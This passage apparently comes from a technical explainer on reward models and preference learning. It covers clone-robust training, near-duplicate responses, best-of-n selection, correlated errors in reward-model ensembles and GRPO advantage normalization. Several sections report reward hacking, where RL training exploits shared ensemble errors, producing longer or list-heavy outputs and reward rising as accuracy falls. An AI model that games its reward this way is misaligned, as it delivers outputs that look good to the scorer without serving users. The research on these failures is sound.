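They represent each response as a point, such as its embedding, and assume that each person's score changes only gradually from one point to the next. A training method is robust to approximate clones if adding a response very close to an existing one has little effect on the learned scores. More precisely, for any tolerance δ there must be a distance ε such that adding a response x′ within ε of an existing response x

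- changes no existing response's score by more than δ, and
- gives x and x′ scores within δ of each other.

The condition applies when the data match the true preference rates for every pair. With less data, a new response could provide useful information, so the scores could reasonably change.

Standard training fails this test. The version they analyse minimizes

−Σ p(x over y) log σ( r(x) − r(y) ) + (η/2) Σ r(x)²

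where p is the observed preference rate, the first sum covers all pairs in both orders, and η is a small penalty that keeps the scores finite. As in the colour example, the resulting scores follow the order of the responses' average win rates. Adding a clone changes those averages, because it counts as an additional opponent.

Their proof uses three responses, called romance, art and food after the experiment described below. In the population, 40% rank them romance, art, food; 30% rank them food, romance, art; and 30% rank them art, food, romance. Each person chooses with some randomness. The averages in the table count a response compared with itself as half a win.

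| | Win rate against romance | Against art | Against food | Average | Average after copying food | Weighted average after copying food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Art | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Food | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

Romance has the highest average at first. Art usually beats food and romance usually loses to it, so adding a copy of food moves art into first place, although nobody's preferences have changed.

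The solution is to give each response a weight w and minimize

−Σ w(x) w(y) p(x over y) log σ( r(x) − r(y) ) + (η/2) Σ w(x) r(x)²

The weight of a response x is the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to x than to any other response in the data. Exact copies split their weight evenly. In the table, food and its copy get 1/6 each while romance and art keep 1/3 each, so adding the copy doesn't change the weighted averages.

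Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust to approximate clones. When x′ is very close to x, the two share roughly the weight that x had before, and the other weights hardly change. People also choose x′ over other responses about as often as they choose x. The function to minimize therefore changes only slightly, and the penalty ensures that the scores also change only slightly.

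Merging the data for exact copies before training is an easier solution. This doesn't work for approximate copies, because any merging rule needs a cut-off, and a small change in the distance between two responses could then cause a sudden change in the scores.

Another experiment used the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote descriptions focused on romance, art or food, and simulated annotators with the same three orders of preference. A second dataset added descriptions focused on restaurants, near-duplicates of those about food. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons. With standard training, romance had the highest average score in the first dataset and art in the second, as the theory predicts. With the weighted method, the average scores for the three topics stayed about the same.

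The researchers point out that their experiment doesn't show how often clones cause trouble in practice, because they instructed the model to write about separate topics. The theory also assumes that every pair of responses is compared many times, but a response from a language model often appears in only one comparison. They suggest combining similar responses into clusters, which would bring back some of the difficulties of grouping.

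The weights depend on how developers define the space of possible responses. The experiment used a cube in the space of embeddings, and other choices gave similar results. (Berriaud and Wattenhofer independently proposed a different weighting scheme in 2025.)

This method protects the learned scores from duplicates in the training data, but it doesn't correct a softmax over a set that contains duplicates. The definition requires clones such as "cat" and "feline" to have nearly equal scores, so the softmax still gives "dog" about 1/3.

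The method also doesn't correct errors that were there before the duplicates. In the colour example, it would lower the predicted share of people who prefer red to blue from 75% to 58%, the figure without extra wordings of "green", but the true share is 40%.

Using the same weights in the softmax does not reliably solve the problem with duplicates, because the weights of approximate clones can be very uneven. In one of the paper's illustrations, responses are points in a square, and a new point is added close to one in the corner. The new point gets a weight of 0.395 and the old one keeps only 0.025, because most of the nearby space is on the new point's side. This does little harm in training, where the two have almost the same preference rates, but in a softmax it would make the new point about sixteen times as likely to be chosen as the old one.

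### Judges that read all the responses together

The most flexible option is a model that reads the whole set before it scores any response:

P(i from S) = e^f(i,S) / Σ e^f(j,S), summing over every j in S

The score f(i,S) depends on the other responses, so the odds of "dog" against "cat" can change when the set also includes "feline". Such a model could also learn the attraction effect, which none of the random utility models above can represent.

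A judge that reads the whole set together can make such adjustments, but it won't necessarily do so. jev-1.13.0 reads all its options at once, yet in the added-paraphrase experiment the odds changed by only about half as much as full substitution would require. To learn how people respond to similarity, a judge needs to train on people's choices from many sets, some with near-duplicates and some without. Training only on pairs provides no data on how a third response affects those choices.

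The order of the responses can also affect the result, as it did for jev-1.13.0 and for the language models that judged pairs. Averaging over every order is feasible for three responses, which have 6 orders, but not for sixteen, which have about 21 trillion. Rotating the list so that each response appears once in each position takes less computation. With sixteen responses of 500 tokens each, the judge reads 128,000 tokens, compared with 8,000 for a single order. Rotation balances the positions, but each response still comes right after the same one every time, except when it is first in the list. As with pairs, averaging can also make the judge look less sensitive to quality than it is.

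A different design avoids order effects. One network reads each response separately and produces a list of numbers, as an embedding model does. A second, smaller network then compares these lists without information about their order. It can detect that two responses are similar, but it might miss a difference that the first network didn't record, such as one wrong date in a long answer.

The table shows the probability that each correction gives "dog", where the true share is 0.50.

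| Correction | "dog" | Data needed | What it corrects | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.33 | Held-out pairs | Scores that are all too far apart or too close together | All effects of similarity |
| ResponseRank | 0.33 | Pairs with response times or another sign of strength | Relative sizes of score differences | Overall scale and effects of similarity |
| Grouping | 0.50 | A reliable way to find near-duplicates | Clear duplicates | Partial similarity |
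| Nested logit | 0.41 at λ = 0.5; 0.48 at λ = 0.1 | Groups, plus choices from sets or pairs of unequal quality | Partial similarity, including in pairs | Responses that belong to several groups |
| Correlated probit | 0.43 at ρ = 0.8 | The same choices, plus a way to predict correlations | Overlapping similarities | Errors in the predicted correlations; attraction effects |
| Mixture of Plackett-Luce models | 0.47 in the example | Long rankings, or several choices by each person | Differences between types of people | Duplicates within each type |
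| Ensemble calibrated on pairs | Anywhere from 0 to 0.50 | Several votes on every pair | Shares of votes on pairs | Choices from larger sets |
| Clone-robust training | 0.33 | Many comparisons, plus embeddings | Scores distorted by duplicates in the training data | Duplicates in the set being scored |
| Judge that reads the whole set | Depends on training | People's choices from many varied sets | Potentially any effect of the other responses | Order effects and high cost |

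## Using the scores to choose among samples

### What each use requires

Best-of-n sampling picks the highest-scoring of several sampled responses, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Other uses depend on the sizes of the score differences or on the probabilities.

| Use | What has to be right | Effect of tripling all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n sampling | Order of the responses to one prompt | None |
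| Asking a person when the model is unsure | Probability that people prefer the top response | The developer asks too rarely |
| Training another model on soft labels (probabilities instead of winners) | Pairwise probabilities | The other model becomes overconfident |
| Sampling responses in proportion to their popularity | First-choice probabilities | Popular responses appear too often |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for change | Sizes of score differences | Same as cutting the penalty to a third |
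| Reinforcement learning with rewards standardized within a group | Relative sizes of differences within the group | None |

Suppose asking a person counts as a loss of 1 and a wrong choice as a loss of 4. Asking is worthwhile whenever the top response has less than a 0.75 chance of being the one people prefer. In the earlier example with 300 comparisons, the calibrated model predicts 0.62 or 0.73, so the developer asks about every pair, for a total loss of 300. With tripled scores, the predictions are 0.82 and 0.95, so the developer never asks and makes the wrong choice for 103 pairs, for a total loss of 412.

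Near-duplicates can make this decision wrong even if the model is calibrated on pairs. Suppose 90% of people prefer one answer to another, and a set of sixteen responses contains fifteen wordings of the popular answer and one of the other. The softmax gives each popular wording a probability of only 0.066, so the developer would ask a person although the choice is fairly clear. Adding up the fifteen probabilities gives 0.993, which is too high. Grouping the wordings before applying the softmax gives the correct 0.90. Developers need to make the same correction when they sample responses in proportion to their popularity.

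When responses are similar, pairwise preferences and first choices from the full set can rank them differently. In the earlier example with three buses and a train, people prefer any bus to the train, but the train is the most common first choice. For best-of-n sampling, the pairwise order is usually the relevant one, because a user who receives only one response never chooses from the set. The softmax's errors on near-duplicates therefore don't by themselves lead to a bad pick.

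Near-duplicates reduce the benefit of sampling. If the quality of unrelated responses has a standard deviation of 1, the best of sixteen is on average 1.77 above the mean. If fifteen of the sixteen are equally good wordings of one answer, the developer is choosing between only two answers, and the average gain falls to 0.56.

### The argument that order is enough

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, question whether reward models need the Bradley-Terry model. Bradley-Terry comes from settings where the same players compete many times. When they wrote, Chatbot Arena had 130 language models and over 1.7 million votes, so each language model had been in more than 26,000 comparisons on average. A response in a preference dataset usually appears in only one. N responses therefore give N/2 comparisons, but estimating a separate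 score for each response would take at least on the order of N log N comparisons.

Reward models avoid this problem by predicting scores from features of the text. Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, a neural network trained this way on embeddings learns the correct preference probabilities as the data grow. Bradley-Terry is therefore a legitimate choice, but they argue that it isn't a necessary one. To pick the best response, a reward model only has to satisfy

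( r̂(A) − r̂(B) ) × ( r(A) − r(B) ) > 0

for every pair, where r is the true score and r̂ the learned one. They call this order consistency. Any strictly increasing transformation of the true scores has it, however wrong the resulting probabilities are.

An alternative is to train an ordinary classifier. Each comparison becomes two separate training examples, with the chosen response labelled as a win and the rejected one as a loss. The classifier learns how likely a response is to win against a typical opponent, and the response's score is its log-odds of winning.

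One study compared Bradley-Terry reward models with classifiers in more than 12,000 training runs, using six base language models and two datasets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. An existing reward model supplied the simulated annotators' labels and scored the results. For each test prompt, the newly trained reward model picked the best of 500 responses. The classifiers generally did better, except when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. As the error rate rose towards 38%, the performance of the Bradley-Terry models fell more than that of the classifiers.

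These results support the argument for best-of-n sampling, which the experiments measured. They don't show that the classifier's scores would work for uses that need probabilities. Suppose half of the responses to a prompt score 2 and half score 0, so that a good response beats a poor one 88% of the time. Against a random opponent, good responses win 69% of the time and poor ones 31%. The difference in log-odds is 1.60, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to 83%. The order is right but the probability is too low, and the error depends on the mix of opponents.

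The theoretical guarantee also applies to fewer cases than the argument does, because it requires the learned model to agree with more than 85% of the annotations. Even a perfect model can't do this if annotators make mistakes on more than 15% of the pairs, as they did in many of the experiments.

The simulated annotators shared a single true score for each response and made mistakes at exactly the rate Bradley-Terry predicts, so "the right order" had a clear meaning. In the colour example, 60% of people prefer blue to red, but a reward model trained on all pairs puts red first. The difficulty there is learning the right order in the first place.

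Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the scores, not just their order, because the language model learns to maximize its average reward. Suppose a cautious style always scores 1, while a bold style scores 2 half the time and −1 half the time, for an average of 0.5. If a reward model gives the best responses 5 instead of 2, the order stays the same, but the bold style now averages 2, so training favors it over the cautious style.

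Sun and colleagues also sampled ten responses per prompt and trained reward models on comparisons between the two with middling scores. These models often failed to improve best-of-500 selection. Comparing responses to different prompts helped a great deal in this case. Randomly chosen pairs differed in score about as little as the middling pairs, which suggests that ordinary preference datasets contain many uninformative comparisons. It is unclear whether people could make comparisons across prompts, since they would have to decide, for example, whether an explanation of photosynthesis is better than a recipe.

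### Checking the order within each prompt

A reward model or judge can seem accurate overall and still rank responses to the same prompt badly. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 rated four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores, which many developers would consider acceptable. But picking the highest-rated response achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over random selection. The pick was the best response for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% by chance.

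The overall correlation is misleading because most of the variation in scores is between prompts (74% for the judge's scores and 81% for the reference scores). The judge's scores tended to be higher on prompts with better responses, but this doesn't help to choose among responses to the same prompt, where the correlation was only 0.27.

Ties were another problem. The judge used only about 20 different ratings and gave both responses the same rating in 67% of pairs. Some ties do little harm, because two of the four responses came from the same language model with the same instructions and may often have been near-duplicates. But the reference scores tied in only 16% of pairs, so the judge missed many real differences.

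On a separate set of 7,000 pairs, asking the judge directly which of two responses was better reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. Landesberg then found that the probabilities the judge stated had an average calibration error of 0.12, compared with 0.27 for probabilities taken from its output tokens. A developer could use the judge's choices with some confidence but would still have reason to distrust both kinds of probability.

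### Errors that similar responses share

If a reward model overrates length, it overrates every long response, so its errors on those responses are correlated. This is different from correlation between people's tastes. Lambert mentions length bias as one of the unexpected difficulties of RLHF.

A linear reward model shows when such errors matter. It describes response i by a list of features x(i) and multiplies them by a list of weights w:

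r(i) = w · x(i)

The last layer of an ordinary reward model has this form. With Bradley-Terry, fitting the weights is logistic regression on the differences between the features of two responses. If d is that difference for a training pair and p is the predicted probability, the uncertainty of the weights is approximately

V = ( Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ )⁻¹, summing over all training pairs

V is a covariance matrix. Training pairs of equal length contribute nothing to the estimate of the length weight, so a dataset made up of such pairs leaves it very uncertain. For two new responses, the score difference is w · (x(i) − x(j)), and its variance is

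Var( r(i) − r(j) ) = ( x(i) − x(j) )ᵀ V ( x(i) − x(j) )

This formula includes only the features that differ between the two responses. Suppose the estimated weight for length is 0.5 per 100 words, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The estimated weight for including an example is also 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the errors in the two weights are unrelated. Response A has 500 words and an example, A′ has 500 words and no example, and B has 100 words and no example.

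| Comparison | Score difference | Variance | Variance if we treat the errors as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against A′ | 0.5 | 0.04 | 12.54 |
| A′ against B | 2.0 | 4.00 | 6.50 |
| A against B | 2.5 | 4.04 | 6.54 |

The scores of the two long responses, A and A′, are both very uncertain, but the length error is the same for both and cancels when we compare them. It remains when we compare either of them with B. The reward model's most precise comparison is therefore between A and A′, but a developer who adds the variances of their separate scores would conclude that the scores give no indication of which is better.

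To include this uncertainty in a probability, we average the logistic function over the possible score differences. For a difference with mean m and variance v, a good approximation is

average probability ≈ σ( m / √(1 + πv/8) )

The approximation replaces the logistic curve with a normal cumulative curve, Φ(z√(π/8)), which has the same slope at zero and can be averaged exactly over a normal distribution. For A′ against B, the mean is 2 and the variance is 4. Dividing the mean by √(1 + 4π/8) = 1.60 lowers the probability from σ(2) = 0.88 to σ(1.25) = 0.78. Numerical integration also gives 0.78. For A against A′, the probability stays at 0.62, but it would fall to 0.55 if we treated the errors as independent.

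Averaging never moves a probability across 0.5, so it doesn't change which response of a pair the developer picks. It can change decisions that use a different threshold. For example, a developer who asks a person whenever the probability is below 0.80 would ask about A′ and B after averaging, but not before.

V only covers uncertainty that more data of the same kind would reduce. If annotators pick long responses because they don't read them closely, the weight on length can be estimated precisely and still be higher than careful readers' preferences would support.

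### When a shared error changes the choice

The scores of a whole set of responses can help correct a shared error. If every long response to a prompt scores unusually high, they may all be good, or the reward model may overrate length. Treating the errors as independent ignores the second possibility.

Suppose three long responses score 2.0, 1.8 and 1.6, and a short one scores 1.8. Each score is the response's true quality plus an error, and the quality and the error are each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The four qualities are unrelated.

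1. If the errors are independent, half of each score is quality on average, so the estimated quality is half the score.
2. If the long responses share one error, we estimate it from all three scores. The estimate is their sum divided by 4, or 5.4/4 = 1.35. (Dividing by 4 instead of 3 allows for the fact that the error is zero on average.)
3. Subtracting 1.35 from each long response's score gives its estimated quality. The short response has its own error, so its estimate is still half its score.

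| Response | Score | Estimated quality with independent errors | Estimated quality with a shared length error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long 1 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Long 2 | 1.8 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Long 3 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Short | 1.8 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Treating the errors as independent makes the first long response look best, with a 54% chance of being better than the short one. Accounting for the shared error lowers that chance to 39%, so the short response is the better choice.

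This correction depends on the long responses' qualities being unrelated. If the responses are near-duplicates, they probably share their quality too, and the scores alone can't show whether their content is good or the reward model overrates length. To find out, people would have to rate a few of the responses without being swayed by length.

### Ensembles whose members make the same mistakes

Another way to reduce errors is to average the scores of several reward models. This works if the models make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for the variance of the average error of J models:

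σ² ( 1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J )

Here σ² is the variance of one model's error, and ρ is the correlation between two models' errors on the same response. In the linear example, the correlation was between one model's errors on different responses. With five models and ρ = 0.5, averaging reduces the error variance to 60% of σ². Adding more models at the same correlation can't reduce it below 50%.

Correlations this high are realistic. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine language models used as judges. Together they provided about as much information as 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

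Disagreement between the members of an ensemble, which developers sometimes use to measure uncertainty, doesn't reflect errors that all the members share. With five models and ρ = 0.9, the average error keeps 92% of a single model's variance, but the scores vary around their mean by only 8% of it, so the models would agree closely and could all be wrong. Afrin and Shihab prove that a shared error can't be detected from the scores alone, because the same scores would result if the responses really were better. Shared errors harm best-of-n sampling when they affect only some of the responses to a prompt, such as the long ones, but not when they are the same for every response, because the order then doesn't change.

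They also derive an upper limit on how much quality the developer loses by picking the response with the highest average score. The limit grows with the square root of the log of the number of samples, so going from 4 samples to 16 raises it by about 41%. Actual losses can be far smaller, and in their simulations the average loss was never more than 12% of the limit.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues ran the best-known early experiments on this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They trained T5, a Google language model, from scratch five times with different random seeds, then made five reward models from each copy. For each task, the 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when two models built on different copies each picked the best of the same sixteen responses, they picked different ones more than half the time.

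The ensembles chose better summaries of Reddit posts than single models did. The table shows how often a larger reward model scored the chosen summary above one from the original language model.

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Five models from the same copy of T5 | 87.3% |
| Five models from different copies of T5 | 90.0% |

The larger model was trained on the same preference data, so it may share some of the ensembles' mistakes. A separate language model that wasn't trained on those data also favoured the ensembles.

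The gains did not extend to errors that all the members shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues used an ensemble for reinforcement learning, summaries became twice as long and copied more from the original post. In a dialogue task, about half of the answers became lists, compared with 8% in the training data. Training for factual accuracy instead made summaries shorter, and they left out numbers. In each case, every member of the ensemble scored the change highly.

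Different reward models' scores for the same prompt may also be offset from each other, because Bradley-Terry training doesn't determine the constant added to all of a prompt's scores. These offsets don't change how responses rank by average score, but they make the median or minimum score across models meaningless. To limit the offsets, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty that keeps the sum of the two scores in each training pair close to zero.

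Recent experiments by Afrin and Shihab also found limited benefits. Five judges scored 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems. Choosing the answer with the highest average score was correct for 10% of problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single judge and 37% for choosing a correct answer whenever there was one. The difference between the average and the best judge could be due to chance, and no more complex way of combining the scores was clearly better than averaging. The small language model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, so the results may not apply to stronger models.

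In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a group of evaluators gave a smoother reward than a single one. But with long training, the reward kept rising while accuracy on maths problems fell. The ensembles here are all meant to estimate one score, although ensembles can also represent disagreement among annotators.

### Reward models that output distributions

Instead of one score, a reward model can output a probability for each possible score. The model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* uses ratings from 1 to 9. It takes the probabilities that a language model assigns to these nine digits and rescales them to add up to 1. The probability that A is better than B is then

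P(A over B) = Σ P(A has rating s) × P(B has a rating below s), summing over s from 1 to 9

For best-of-n sampling, the developer picks the response with the highest average rating. Using the most probable rating instead reduced performance by 9% to 18%, mainly because it produced many ties.

The researchers tested the method on 500 role-play questions with five to ten responses each. They measured how often annotators had labelled the top response good.

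| Training method | Role-play data only | With general preference data added |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| Bradley-Terry | 48.6% | 51.2% |
| Distribution of ratings | 49.4% | 54.1% |
| Distribution of ratings, trained with quality labels | 50.7% | 55.8% |

Outputting a distribution helped only a little with the role-play data alone. The method in the last row also used labels of good, normal or bad, so comparing it with standard Bradley-Terry doesn't isolate the benefit of distributions.

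The formula for P(A over B) multiplies two probabilities, so it assumes that the two ratings are independent. That assumption is wrong for near-duplicates. Suppose the model treats a claim in response A as equally likely to be true or false, and A's rating is 3 if the claim is false and 7 if it is true. A′ makes the same claim but is better written, so its rating is 4 if the claim is false and 8 if it is true. A′ is better in both cases, but the formula gives it only a 75% chance of being better because it includes the impossible case where the claim is true in A and false in A′.

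A separate distribution for each response can't solve this, however accurate it is. The model would have to output a joint distribution for the whole set or, as in the linear example, a covariance between the scores. A wide distribution can also result from either a lack of training data or disagreement among people, and its width doesn't show which. A developer would want to collect more comparisons in the first case, but would have to decide whose preference to follow in the second.

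### Standardizing rewards within a group

Duplicates have a different effect in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models by reinforcement learning. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and calculates an advantage for each one:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Suppose one of eight responses is correct and gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0. The average is 1/8 and the standard deviation is √7/8, or about 0.33. The correct response's advantage is therefore (7/8)/(√7/8) = √7, or about 2.65. If four of the eight are correct, the average and the standard deviation are both 1/2, and each correct response has an advantage of 1.

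| Correct responses out of 8 | Advantage of each correct response | Advantage of each wrong response | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |

The same correct response therefore gets a much larger advantage if the other seven reword one wrong answer than if some of them repeat the right answer. The difference comes from the normalization and is not a calibration error, since the rewards of 1 and 0 can be exactly right in every row.

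Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, for rewards of 0 and 1, the GRPO update is the standard deviation of the rewards multiplied by the difference between the average gradients of the correct and wrong responses. For the same difference, the update is therefore largest when half the responses are correct, and a response with an advantage of 2.65 doesn't give its prompt as a whole more influence. If all the responses are correct or all are wrong, the group contributes nothing to the update.

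Standardizing also removes any error in the scale of the scores. Multiplying every reward by 3 triples both the numerator and the denominator, so a badly overconfident reward model gives the same advantages as a calibrated one. But standardizing also magnifies small differences. If seven near-duplicates score 2.00 and an eighth scores 2.01, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as the only correct answer in a group of eight would get. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) derives this result for any gap, however small. (Its figure is 2.47 because it divides by G − 1 instead of G when calculating the variance of G scores.) When a group contains only near-duplicates, errors in the reward model can therefore determine which wording the language model learns to use.

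Dividing instead by the standard deviation of a whole batch of prompts gives such groups little influence. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division. The only correct response in eight then has an advantage of 0.875, compared with 0.5 for a correct response in an even split, so rare successes still get more weight, but by a smaller margin. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that omitting the division cuts the advantage of a single success in eight nearly threefold, which developers may have to offset with a higher learning rate.

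Subtracting the group's average reward can itself cause bias, because the average comes from only a few samples and GRPO ignores groups where every response has the same reward. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of this bias but doesn't remove it.

Developers might discourage repetition by lowering the reward of responses that have near-duplicates in the group. The rewards would then depend on the group, and dividing by their standard deviation could distort them further. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026), a diversity bonus was meant to keep two answers in use. The division shifted the final balance between them by up to 0.19, and the size of the shift rose and fell as the group size changed. The paper's main methods all omit the division for this reason.
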